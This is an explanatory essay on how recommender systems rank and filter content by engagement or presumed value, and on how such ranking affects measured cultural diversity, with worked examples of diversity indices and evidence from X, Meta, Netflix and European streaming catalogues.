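# How ranking and filtering content by its presumed value affects cultural diversity

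## How AI systems rank and filter content by its presumed value

A recommender system is software that selects items for a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through, and puts them in order. Recommender systems choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video and the songs in an automatic playlist. Unlike search engines, they often work without a query (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). The user of a feed usually hasn't asked for anything in particular, so the system needs a standard for what counts as a good item. On most large platforms the main standard is engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, watch, like, share or reply. Many systems now also estimate the item's value to the user over time or to society. The standard affects which songs, films, stories and languages find an audience,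 and therefore how varied a culture people encounter.

### The steps of a recommender

Twitter (now X) users wrote about 400 million posts a day and each read a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (Lasser and Poechhacker, 2025). No system can examine every post closely for every user, so the work is done in stages, starting with rough methods that need little computation and ending with methods that need much more. X is unusually well documented because the company published much of its code in March 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the system as it stood then.

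For each request, the system first collects roughly 1,500 posts, about half from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts the user does not. A simple statistical model, the Light Ranker, reduces this set. A neural network, the Heavy Ranker, then uses several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past behaviour to estimate, for each remaining post, the probability that the user will take each of several actions, such as replying, reposting, liking or watching the video.

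A filter here means any step that removes items below a threshold, so that no later stage can rank them. A patient user may scroll down to a low-ranked post, but can't reach one that a filter removed. Filtering can happen at more than one point. Lasser and Poechhacker put the removal of clearly illegal material before the selection of candidates.

Next comes scoring. X multiplies each predicted probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

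S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

In 2023, X gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Suppose X predicts that a user has a 3% chance of replying to post A, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 10% chance of liking it, while the chances for post B are 1%, 10% and 40%. Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results for these three actions gives A a score of 0.475 and B a score of 0.435, so A goes first. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight to 5.0. With the other two weights unchanged, A would fall to 0.22 and B to 0.35, so B would go first even though nothing about the posts or the user had changed. Li and Gao also distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which reflect the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth.

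The last step, re-ranking, reorders a list that an earlier stage has selected. The video platform Dailymotion does this in a home feed it announced in 2023. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the re-ranking brings in videos that express a strong or different opinion on topics the user has enjoyed.

### Why platforms rank by engagement, and why they add other signals

Platforms that live on advertising want people to stay. To decide which posts to show first, they can use predicted likes and shares, which are a fairly good guide to how long people stay and whether they return. Ordering items by these predictions is called engagement-based ranking, and experiments support its use for this purpose. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gathers the public evidence, following a one-day workshop with 18 people,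 most of them from large platforms. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. However, these comparisons tested each platform's whole production system, which contains much besides engagement predictions, so the differences can't be attributed to those predictions alone.

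Engagement and quality often diverge. Many workshop participants reported negative correlations between the two, some of them large, with the strongest for political and health content. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that posts with very high reach drew more "bad for the world" survey answers than the average post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that ranking by what users said they wanted made emotionally charged, divisive posts less prominent than engagement-based ranking did. However, ranking by stated preferences may also strengthen bias towards the user's own side.

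Platforms also have a commercial reason to rank content by quality. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook switched off many of the quality terms in the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the rank of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. Outsiders know these results through leaked documents and quotations in books, so the details are hard to check, but both suggest that a two-week experiment can show the opposite of the long-term effect.

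It is less clear how far platforms have acted on this. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about single items ("Is this post worth your time?") and trained models to predict the answers for everyone else. But KGI judged the use of surveys "far from pervasive", and its *Better Feeds* (2025) faults some platforms for putting clicks and likes ahead of stronger signals of long-term value. Companies that send staff to a workshop on non-engagement signals are probably not typical, which may explain the difference between the two accounts. The predictions are also weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its model's predictions and people's actual answers.

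### Where a value score comes from

Value-based ranking orders items by an estimate of their long-term worth to the user or their benefit to society. The value model is the rule or trained model that gives each item its value score, though platform engineers often use the term for the whole scoring formula, including engagement. The score can be based on a prediction about the user, someone's judgment of what is good for society, or what users say they value.

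*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used survey answers to rank videos in a large feed. Right after a video, people were asked how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like it. The researchers used 63,708 answers from 18 countries to train a model that estimates the probability that a given user would answer positively about a given video. A video gets a fixed boost if that probability is above 0.76 and a demotion if it is below 0.38, with larger demotions for lower probabilities. Between those thresholds, its score doesn't change. In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, and reported content fell by 1.36%.

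This question may not measure benefit to the user, because it is about coming back, which is also what Meta wants. The same researchers tested a question much closer to the ordinary idea of worth, "Was this video worth your time?" Using those answers left the accuracy of predicting who would return the next day at 78%, while using answers to the question about returning raised it to 83%. A platform that chooses its measure of value by how well it predicts return may therefore pass over the one closest to what people mean by value. Bakhshi and colleagues write that their results do not establish longer-run value to users.

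The simplest way to judge how much content benefits society is to ask an expert. Stray and colleagues report that editors at the Swedish public broadcaster rate each story for its importance, public service value and lifespan. A newsroom can do this because professionals make everything it publishes. A social network cannot have editors read 400 million posts a day, so for a long time its ranking formulas left out subtle social aims.

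*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2024), by Chenyan Jia, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes a way to build democratic values into feed ranking. Social scientists had already broken anti-democratic attitudes down into measurable parts, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. The researchers rewrote the definitions of those parts as instructions for a large language model, which rated how far each post promoted each attitude. Posts with high combined ratings moved down the feed. In their experiments, American partisans who saw the reordered feed felt less hostile to the other party afterwards. In principle, researchers can use the same method to turn any attitude or value with a careful written definition into a ranking objective. Other designers rely on the audience's judgment instead. Bridging-based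 ranking, for example, moves up items that win approval from groups that usually disagree.

The remaining source is what users say they want. *Bonsai* (2025) lets people describe in ordinary language what they want from their feed, then builds the feed from that description instead of from a platform-wide quality measure. Other designs offer a slider for each value.

### The value score as a weighted sum

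Whatever the source, the usual arithmetic is the same as at X, with value labels in place of predicted clicks. If v₁, v₂ and so on are an item's labels (how informative it is, say, or how hateful), its value score is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

with negative weights for labels that the designers want less of. In practice most platforms add such terms to an engagement score. Cunningham and colleagues note that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments.

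When a ranking score is a weighted sum, strength on one label can make up for weakness on another at a fixed rate. Under X's 2023 weights, a rise in the predicted chance of a reply added 27 times as much to a post's score as an equal rise in the chance of a like. Li and Gao argue that letting one label offset another helps posts from unreliable sources, which draw more of their engagement from one-click reactions. In their simulation of X's ranking, calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between less and more credible sources, and sometimes widened it. Holding back a post's score until its predicted replies and quotations passed a threshold did narrow the gap. The simulation shows that the form of the rule can matter more than its weights, but it covers only one platform and sorts posts by the credibility of the sites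 they link to, which is a rough stand-in for truth.

### Mixed aims

Few real systems serve a single aim. Franck and Peitz's *Recommendation Power* (2026), an analysis of platforms under European competition rules, uses independent advice as its benchmark, meaning roughly what a disinterested adviser would recommend. It lists fifteen other objectives that can lead a platform to depart from that benchmark.

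| Group | Objectives in the taxonomy of Franck and Peitz |
|---|---|
| Immediate value capture | Commissions on third-party sales; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more from users; sponsored recommendations; creating advertising space; learning preferences |
| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; dependence on the platform's ecosystem; preserving its position as gateway |
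| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

Only one of the fifteen, welfare and public interest, is the kind of aim claimed for value-based ranking, and the other fourteen may affect the same list at the same time. Meta's survey model would fit at least as well under engagement and retention. Franck and Peitz add that users and businesses often cannot tell whether an item is prominent because it is relevant, because someone paid, or because the platform is favouring its own products. A value label in the formula is therefore weak evidence of what the whole system is for.

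### Who sets the value model, and what makes it fixed

Before a system can rank by a value, someone has to turn the value into a measurement. Stray and colleagues, several of whom worked at large platforms, describe the usual process. A team defines the quality it wants in writing, human raters use the definition to label examples, and engineers train a model on those examples to predict the label for everything else. Product teams usually make the choices involved in each step. Stray and colleagues consider how to decide which values should take priority a major open problem.

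Cunningham and colleagues write that a platform could look for a harmlessly worded survey question to justify a more controversial demotion of content. They cite former Facebook employees who said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Some ranking systems have been designed more openly, but the examples are small. In one, representatives of the people affected helped define the ranking function for a service that matches surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks.

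A fixed value model uses the same criteria and weights for everyone and does not change them as people or cultures change. It can still allow heavy personalisation. X's probabilities differ for every user, so their feeds can differ, but in the formula that Li and Gao describe, a reply is worth 27 likes for every user. The thresholds in Meta's experiment work the same way.

Ranking criteria also vary in how fixed they are. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to move political posts up, which made its weights depend on the topic, though not on the user. X changed its weights between 2023 and 2026. Stray and colleagues warn that what people consider important changes over time, as does the meaning of the labels that raters apply, so they want teams to keep checking a measure against new human judgments. A system like *Bonsai* is much less fixed, since each person supplies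 the criteria and can rewrite them. Even there, a single model shared by all users may select the posts that match each person's stated aims.

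## What counts as cultural diversity, and how it is measured

A change in ranking can make each user's feed more mixed while making different users' feeds more alike. Whether cultural diversity has then risen or fallen depends on the definition. UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) defines it as "the manifold ways in which the cultures of groups and societies find expression", and includes the ways people create, distribute and enjoy works. Researchers studying the effects of ranking need a narrower definition, based on things they can count.

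### Within a feed, between feeds and overall

Within-person variety is how much the items one person sees differ from each other. Between-person variety is how much the items one person sees differ from those other people see. Overall spread is how evenly total attention is divided among all items, creators or cultures. Suppose a music service plays everyone the same hour of fado, cumbia and Korean pop. Within-person variety is high, but there is no between-person variety. If the service instead played each listener only one of these styles, and varied the style between listeners, within-person variety would be low and between-person variety high, but total attention could be spread just as evenly.

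Homogenisation means a fall in between-person variety or in overall spread. Concern about "filter bubbles", feeds that give people only more of what they already like, is largely about within-person variety. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. *Social Physics* (2026), a manifesto for studying society with the methods of physics, recommends measuring diversity at several levels, from individual repertoires to global production. It notes that global connections can make some practices more uniform while giving people access to more variety.

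### What people make, what they can find and what they watch

A ranking system directly affects what users are shown, but affects what people produce only indirectly, through the audience and income creators can expect. Users also consume only some of what they are shown. A measure of variety therefore has to specify whether it covers works produced, shown or consumed.

In European video-on-demand catalogues, counting different titles gives a different result from counting how widely they are carried. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *US works dominate European VOD availability* covers catalogues in the EU in June 2025. European works made up 46% of the different titles on offer, and US works 33%. In the count of "presences", which includes a title once for every catalogue that carries it, the European share was 32% and the US share 48%. So although more of the titles are European,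 a typical catalogue has more US works.

Viewing is more concentrated still. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* (2025) found that less than 0.1% of works took about 14% of viewing time on four large subscription services in nine EU countries. Grece and Tran, in *Promotion of European works*, compare shares of the catalogue with shares of viewing time. European works made up 23% of television seasons in the catalogues and 24% of viewing time, but these similar totals hide large differences by country of origin. Works from the viewer's own EU country made up 3% of the catalogue but 8% of viewing time, while works from other EU countries made up 10% of the catalogue but 6% of viewing time. Works from outside both Europe and the United States made up 24% of the catalogue but 14% of viewing time. These figures can't separate the effect of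 ranking from the effects of taste, marketing and language.

### Which differences to count

Two items can differ in language, place of origin, genre, source, viewpoint or the values they express. A feed of comedies, thrillers and documentaries is varied in genre even if a few Californian studios made all of them.

Language is one of the easier properties to check. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, examined the homepages shown to new users. In Bishkek, the mixed-language capital, Kyrgyz and Russian videos appeared about equally often. The audit found no statistically significant difference in the mix in Kochkor, a Kyrgyz-speaking area. An even split between two languages would score well on most measures of variety, even though it gave Kyrgyz-speaking children a great deal of Russian.

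*Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) measured the place of origin of films that a language model recommended to users it knew almost nothing about. When the prompt contained no personal details, 91.3% of the recommendations were Western. The share fell to 22.0% for "a Japanese" user, but only to 85.3% for "a Muslim" user. The model could therefore recommend non-Western films, but it rarely did so by default.

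A work's source is its publisher, channel or creator, which is usually recorded. Viewpoint takes more judgment to label, since ten newspapers can print the same opinion. The values a work expresses are even harder to label, because someone has to define each value and rate the works for it. The choice of categories also affects measured diversity. If a service files everything outside English under "international", it could replace twenty of those languages with one without changing its measured diversity.

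### Four measures

For a single list, the commonest measure is average pairwise distance, also called intra-list diversity. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems*, define it for a list of n items as

D = (sum of d(i, j) over all ordered pairs of different items) / (n(n − 1))

where d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j. In the simplest version, d is 1 if the two items belong to different genres and 0 if they belong to the same one. Other versions calculate distance from patterns in who watched what, so that two songs in different languages may count as close because they have the same fans. Zhao and colleagues report a criticism that distance-based scores often fail to match the variety users perceive, and that measures built on genre match it better.

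Overlap between users compares two people's sets of items, A and B:

J = (number of items in both A and B) / (number of items in A or B or both)

This quantity, the Jaccard index, runs from 0 when two people's sets have nothing in common to 1 when they are identical. The higher its average over all pairs of users, the less variety there is between people.

The other two measures describe how evenly attention is spread. If N items receive amounts of attention x₁, x₂ and so on, with an average of x̄, the Gini coefficient is

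G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N²x̄)

It is 0 when every item gets the same attention and approaches 1 when a single item out of many gets everything. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

When n items have equal shares, the measure equals 1/n, so it also reflects the number of items. Ecologists make a similar distinction. *Diversity*, a philosophical article, lists richness (the number of kinds) and evenness (how equal their numbers are) as separate criteria for a measure of ecological diversity.

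The difference matters when researchers apply the Gini coefficient to one person. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) calculate it over only the items a person has consumed. Someone who plays two songs equally often then gets a Gini of 0, as does someone who plays two hundred equally often. The Herfindahl index would be 0.5 for the first and 0.005 for the second.

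### Four people and four genres

Suppose four people each see four items from a catalogue of sixteen, which has four items in each of four genres. In the first arrangement, each person sees the four items of their own favourite genre. In the second, all four people see the same four items, one from each genre. In the third, each person sees one item from every genre, but no two people see the same item.

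| Measure | Own genre only | Same four items | One item per genre, none shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise distance within a feed, by genre | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap between two people, by item | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Overlap between two people, by genre | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Herfindahl index, by genre | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Herfindahl index, by item | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Gini coefficient, by item, over all sixteen | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

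In all three arrangements, each genre gets a quarter of the total attention, so the Herfindahl index by genre is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. An auditor who had only the platform's totals by genre could not tell the arrangements apart. Data on individual items would distinguish the second from the others, because twelve of its sixteen items have no audience. The auditor would need to know what each person saw to distinguish the first from the third.

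Barlacchi and colleagues found something similar with realistic data. They simulated two years of purchases on Amazon and of listening on the music service Last.fm, using eight recommender systems and varying how often people followed the recommendations. On Last.fm, the more people relied on recommendations, the more evenly each person's listening was spread by the end of the simulation. On Amazon, greater reliance generally made total purchases more concentrated. With one system, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did, and with three systems the average overlap between shoppers more than doubled. This combination of more individual variety and less collective variety is called the diversity paradox. With at least one system, listeners mostly redistributed their plays among artists they already knew, so part of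 the individual gain was weaker than it looks. Individual variety also fell over simulated time, however much people relied on the recommendations.

### Separating filter bubbles from homogenisation

Until recently, some researchers treated filter bubbles and homogenisation as two ends of one scale, so that less of one had to mean more of the other. Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, built a simulation to measure the two separately. Genre is a position on a line. Each of 1,000 users has a preferred position p, each item has a position g and a quality q, and a user who consumes the item gets a benefit of

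U = q − |p − g|

Users know q and g only roughly, so they also rely on any information the recommender provides. Each user consumes one item per round for 100 rounds. Between-person variety, B, is the variance of the users' average positions. Within-person variety, W, is the average variance of the positions that each user consumed. Because all users consume the same number of items, the variance of everything consumed is exactly B + W. The same total can therefore occur when each user consumes a wide range of items but users have similar averages, or when each consumes a narrow range but their averages differ.

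Anwar and colleagues define the filter bubble effect as B/W, where B is how much consumption differs between users and W is the range that an average user consumes. Recommenders that used past consumption reduced the effect, but almost entirely by lowering B, which means that users became more alike. Most users' preferences lay near the middle of the line, so items there were consumed most, and the recommender then passed that popularity on to everyone as a signal of quality. Users with unusual tastes moved towards the middle, while W barely changed.

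In one idealised baseline, which is closer to value-based ranking, the system gave all users the true quality of every item but no information about its genre. W rose and B fell, because people ventured further from their usual genres to reach good items but ended up closer to one another. Anwar and colleagues measure homogeneity as 1/√(B² + W²), which fell because W rose, even though variety between people also fell. So "homogeneity" in a study's summary may mean something quite different from users becoming more alike.

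Their two new recommenders show that B and W need not move in opposite directions. One promoted items that were popular for their genre, which raised W and lowered B. The other promoted high-quality items away from the middle, which raised both. These results depend on a very simple model of culture. A listener who alternates between the two ends of the line has the same average position as one who never leaves the middle, so B does not distinguish them. Quality is also unrelated to genre in the simulation, so it cannot represent a score that systematically favours one culture's works.

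### Concentration on Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how viewing would change if Netflix replaced its recommender, in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They fitted a statistical model of choice to data from about 2 million US users over 35 days in early 2025, when roughly 7,000 titles were available. The model scores each title's appeal to each user and adds a bonus if Netflix recommends it. They then simulated three replacements: recommending titles at random, recommending the most popular titles to everyone, and matrix factorisation, which infers taste from patterns in past viewing and resembles what Netflix used around 2015.

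| Replacement | Engagement | Herfindahl index | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| Most popular titles | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, and the last two columns describe how unevenly viewing is spread over titles. Both older methods would concentrate viewing on far fewer titles than the current system does. One personalised system was much more concentrated than another, so personalisation alone doesn't determine the overall spread. Random recommendations improved the spread only slightly, probably because people still had their own tastes and could search for what they wanted.

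The choice of measure also matters in the popularity row, where the Herfindahl index rose by 42.5% while the Gini coefficient hardly moved. The Herfindahl index squares the shares, which gives the largest ones most of the weight, so it rises sharply when a few hits grow. The Gini coefficient reflects inequality across the whole catalogue, most of which gets little attention under any system. An analyst who looked only at the Gini coefficient would conclude that showing everyone the same hits makes almost no difference to diversity.

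These results are simulated, but the model passed a demanding test. In a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, Netflix made some categories of title more prominent and others less. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts. But Netflix employed or paid all six researchers, and they compared the current system with an untuned version of matrix factorisation, which probably makes the current system look better than it should. The study also measures how viewing is spread across titles rather than cultures, so it would not detect a move from Korean and Spanish series to American ones if viewing became more even across titles at the same time. It also does not measure how much one household's viewing overlaps with another's.

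### Reasons for valuing variety, and the measure that fits each

Slokom (2024), in *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?*, distinguishes descriptive measures, such as those above, from normative ones, which start from a purpose. Ranaivoson (2010), in *The determinants of the diversity of cultural expressions*, a study of the recording industry, similarly argues that cultural policymakers should specify which aspects of diversity they want to increase and which they are willing to give up in return.

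Personal choice is perhaps the simplest purpose of diversity. The Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity (UNESCO, 2001) says that diversity "widens the range of options open to everyone". Measuring this requires looking at what a person could easily find, and consumption is a poor guide to that. Someone who listens only to opera but knows what else is available has lost nothing, while someone who has never come across a video in their own language may have lost a good deal. An average can also hide users who get no variety. If nine users have a variety score of 0.9 and the tenth has 0, the average is still 0.81. In *Looking for Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Logé (2025) therefore proposes a minimum score for each user, with the system replacing the most redundant items in a list until the list reaches it. Logé has not yet tested the proposal.

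Learning, by contrast, depends on consumption, because people learn little from a film they scroll past. The UNESCO declaration says that creative work draws on tradition but flourishes in contact with other cultures. The average pairwise distance among the items a person watches or reads is a reasonable starting measure, but two items can be far apart and both already familiar to that person. A better measure would also include the items' distance from what the person already knows.

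Democratic debate requires people to meet opposing views, which calls for within-person variety of viewpoint. People also need to see some of the same events and arguments, so high between-person variety can harm debate even if it seems desirable on other grounds. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a news provider that wants its readers to share a common picture while each of them sees diverse opinions. A measure called commonality captures how far a whole population is jointly exposed to chosen categories of culture.

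The standard indices are worst at measuring the survival of minority cultures. Suppose three languages have 60%, 39% and 1% of a platform's attention, which gives a Herfindahl index of 0.512. If the third language disappears and its audience moves to the second, the index rises by only 1.5%, to 0.520. The UNESCO convention refers to cultural expressions threatened with extinction, and to the freedom of minorities and indigenous peoples to create, distribute and have access to their own. Measures that fit this concern would track how many new works each small culture produces and how easily its own members can find them. Justified representation would help only if the culture's audience were large enough, because it requires only that every large enough group with a shared preference has at least one member who approves of something in the chosen set.

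Cultural diversity also matters because it protects against mistaken values. A value model records what some people think is worthwhile now, and they may be wrong. If the same mistaken score filters everyone's culture, fewer people will know the alternatives well enough to notice the mistake, and there will be fewer works to draw on in recovering from it. The UNESCO declaration's comparison between cultural diversity and biodiversity supports this argument, though cultures borrow from one another far more freely than species do. Within-person variety matters less here, since a society of specialists could keep many traditions going. The relevant measures are between-person variety and overall spread, above all in what people produce. They should include works that the current score ranks low, because a wide choice among works that all satisfy the same criteria would offer very little protection.

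### The objection that variety has no worth in itself

A sceptic could accept all these reasons and still deny that variety is valuable in itself. Adding miracle-cure and conspiracy videos to a feed of good documentaries increases the average distance between pairs of items. A person who loves one kind of music and gets plenty of it doesn't seem worse off than a person with a mixed playlist. In the Netflix estimates, random recommendations spread viewing slightly more evenly but led to 16% less viewing. The sceptic may add that if variety is only a means, a platform should estimate the benefits directly, include them in its value score, and accept whatever variety results.

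The UNESCO declaration defends diversity largely for its effects, and states that nobody may invoke diversity to infringe human rights. A platform can therefore remove abusive material without contradicting the case for diversity, and can measure diversity among the items that remain.

The sceptic's last step is weaker. A value score usually rates a single item, but several of the benefits come from collections of items. A fourth documentary on the same subject teaches a viewer less than the first did, even if it is just as good. Keeping a language alive takes more than one song, and overlap can only be measured by comparing two people's feeds. A platform could include such benefits only by scoring whole sets of items, which would mean measuring variety. The sceptic also assumes that the estimates are good. In the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues gathered, one platform's predictions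 matched users' survey answers only weakly, so it would be unwise to let a single score decide everything.

Another reply depends on fairness. The UNESCO convention presupposes the equal dignity of all cultures, including those of minorities and indigenous peoples. If a ranking system places works in a small language so low that its speakers can't find them, those speakers can fairly object to how the platform treats them, whether or not anyone else benefits from the language's survival. This is a reason to protect particular people's access to their culture, but not a general reason to raise a diversity index.

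Some people will still feel that a world with more languages and traditions is better even if nobody in it is better off. This view is harder to defend, and ranking policy doesn't have to rely on it, since the other reasons already justify paying attention to variety. But the sceptic is right that those reasons don't justify maximising a diversity score for its own sake.

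## Why a single value score can favour some cultures over others

Suppose a platform gives every song, film and post a value score and shows people the items that score highest. Such a system can favour some cultures over others even if its designers have no wish to. The argument for this has four premises:

- A score given to items one at a time cannot express the worth of a mix.
- Showing only the top scores magnifies small average differences between cultures.
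- One score for everyone removes differences between people.
- Selecting high scores also selects errors in the scores.

All four concern a single moment, with a fixed stock of works and a fixed score. Over time, feedback and creators' responses can change both.

### Variety belongs to sets of items

Variety is a relation between items, so scoring each item separately cannot represent it. Suppose a and b are Yoruba songs, c and d are Welsh songs, and a playlist of two songs is always better with one in each language. If a playlist's worth is the sum of its songs' scores, then c must score higher than b, because the pair a and c is better than a and b. But b must also score higher than c, because the pair b and d is better than c and d. No scores can satisfy both conditions. A ranking may still put one song in each language at the top, but only by chance.

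Designers of value-based feeds have met this problem in practice. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, collected 145 values from six published lists so that a language model could rate posts on X for each one. They dropped every value that a rater could not identify from a single post. This excluded "Diversity of Content", although nobody had judged it unimportant. After this and two other checks, 111 values remained, and they merged those that tended to occur in the same posts, leaving 78.

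Ranking by individual scores has a theoretical justification, the probability ranking principle. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) explains that if the benefit of a list is the sum of each item's expected benefit, weighted by the attention its position gets, then sorting from highest to lowest expected benefit gives the user the most benefit. The weak point is the assumption that the items' benefits can simply be added. In an example from *Ranking with Diverse Intents and Correlated Contents* (2013), each of nine documents has a two-thirds chance of suiting the next user, and a tenth has a one-third chance. Under the principle, the tenth goes last. Suppose the nine all suit the same users and the tenth suits everyone else. Users then look at four documents on average to find a suitable one, but moving the tenth up to second place cuts the average to 1.3.

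*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the fact that people use only a few of the items they see. In its example, a viewer has a 70% chance of wanting a romance and a 30% chance of wanting an action film, and the recommender doesn't know which. A film of the wrong genre is worth nothing, and the worth of a film of the right genre varies at random, with an average of 1 here. An item-by-item score picks a list of ten romances, whose expected values add up to 7.0, over a list of seven romances and three action films, whose expected values add up to 5.8. But the viewer will watch only one film, and the best film on the mixed list is worth about 15% more on average than the best of ten romances.

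The best mix depends on how much films vary in worth. In long lists, if no film can exceed some maximum, romances should take less than 70% of the places. If a few films are far better than the rest, romances should take more, because any additional romance might be a masterpiece.

A score can measure something other than expected worth. Suppose ten safe works are each certain to be worth 1, and ten experimental works each have a 10% chance of being worth 9 and are otherwise worth nothing. Ranking by expected worth puts the safe works first, at 1 each against 0.9, but the best of the ten experimental works is worth 5.9 on average. Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, analyse this as a problem of choosing a team by testing candidates separately. They prove that if only the best performance counts, scoring each candidate's potential (the expected best result of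 several tries) always gives a reasonably good team. They also prove that no individual score can guarantee this for certain other kinds of team, including some whose worth depends on how many different perspectives the members bring. Cultural diversity is more like a range of perspectives than a search for one best work, so a better score for each item would solve only part of the problem.

Something similar happens when AI developers select text for training language models. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), quality filters favour text that resembles a reference collection, such as educational writing, and often cause "diversity collapse" by excluding valuable text from underrepresented domains. The paper proposes choosing documents by how much they widen the range of the set, which improved accuracy across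 seven tests by up to 1.31% over existing methods. The effect of the filters shows that scoring items separately can narrow a real collection, though training text is not the same as the culture people encounter.

### Small average differences grow at the top

Suppose two musical traditions each supply half the songs on a service. In both, value scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but one tradition's average is 0.5 higher. The scores overlap so much that a random song from the higher-scoring tradition outscores a random song from the other only 64% of the time. The imbalance becomes much larger when the service keeps only the top-scoring songs.

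| Songs the service keeps | Share from the higher-scoring tradition | Share from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 60% | 40% |
| Top tenth | 71% | 29% |
| Top hundredth | 80% | 20% |
| Top thousandth | 85% | 15% |

The share grows because, towards the top of a normal distribution, the number of songs falls by a larger proportion with each step up in score. With scores measured from the lower tradition's average, the higher-scoring tradition has e^(0.5x − 0.125) songs at score x for each one from the other. That is about 1.5 songs at a score of 1 and 4.0 at a score of 3. A smaller gap has much less effect. If the averages differed by 0.1, the higher-scoring tradition would have 57% of the songs in the top hundredth. If the number of songs fell by the same proportion with each step, the ratio would stop growing.

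Recommenders often select severely. Someone who reads fifteen of X's roughly 1,500 candidates sees the top hundredth. Position within the list then adds to the imbalance. Singh and Joachims describe six job applicants whose relevance to employers runs from 0.80 down to 0.75 in steps of 0.01. The top three are men and the other three are women, so the groups' averages differ by 0.03. If attention at position j is proportional to 1/log(1 + j), a common assumption, the women get about 45% less of it than the men. (Singh and Joachims give 30%, which seems to be the difference as a share of what the top position gets.)

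A gap in scores between traditions does not establish a gap in merit. One tradition may hold 80% of the top hundredth because its songs really are better by the chosen standard, but the gap could also come from errors in scoring. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had AI raters score the same answers in 23 languages. Average scores differed between languages by up to about half a point on a five-point scale, and acceptance rates under a shared threshold differed by up to 43 percentage points. The raters were more generous to Hindi and Hebrew than to English and French, so such errors don't always favour the dominant culture.

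*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models how judging procedures go wrong, and one of its results suggests a way to tell bias from merit in principle, by comparing the works from each tradition that only just made the cut. Suppose that 80% of the variation in scores within each tradition reflects true quality and the rest is noise. If the whole gap of 0.5 comes from bias, the lower-scoring tradition's works at the cutoff will be better than the other's by 0.4, because they had to overcome the bias. If the whole gap reflects a real difference in quality, they will be worse by 0.1. But this comparison needs a measure of true quality that does not share the score's bias, and people may not agree on one for songs and films.

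### One score for everyone

The simplest fixed value model gives an item the same score for every user. If that score alone determined the order, everyone with the same candidate items would see the same list.

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulated what happens when people's valuations have a common part. The value of item n to user i is

xᵢₙ = vᵢₙ + βvₙ

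where vᵢₙ is personal, vₙ is common to all users, and β is the weight of the common part. Each user chooses 20 of 200 items, one after another, without knowing in advance what any of them is worth. Trying an item also gives the user some information about similar items. The recommender knows the common part of every item's value and combines it with what the user already believes. Aridor and his co-authors compared these users with others who had no recommender, and with a third group whose recommender knew everything.

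The overlap between users' choices increased with β, and was highest with the ordinary recommender and lowest with none. Individual users nevertheless chose from a wider range of items with the recommender, because people without help kept choosing items similar to those they had liked. Users with the recommender also got more value from their choices. Even with the all-knowing recommender, overlap rose as the common part became more important, so "some amount of homogenization is optimal". For example, it is good for everyone to see a film that everyone would love.

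This defence of likeness assumes that the common part is real and that the recommender measures it exactly. A value model only estimates the common part, and may include standards that many users do not share. Any likeness caused by the model's mistakes lacks this benefit.

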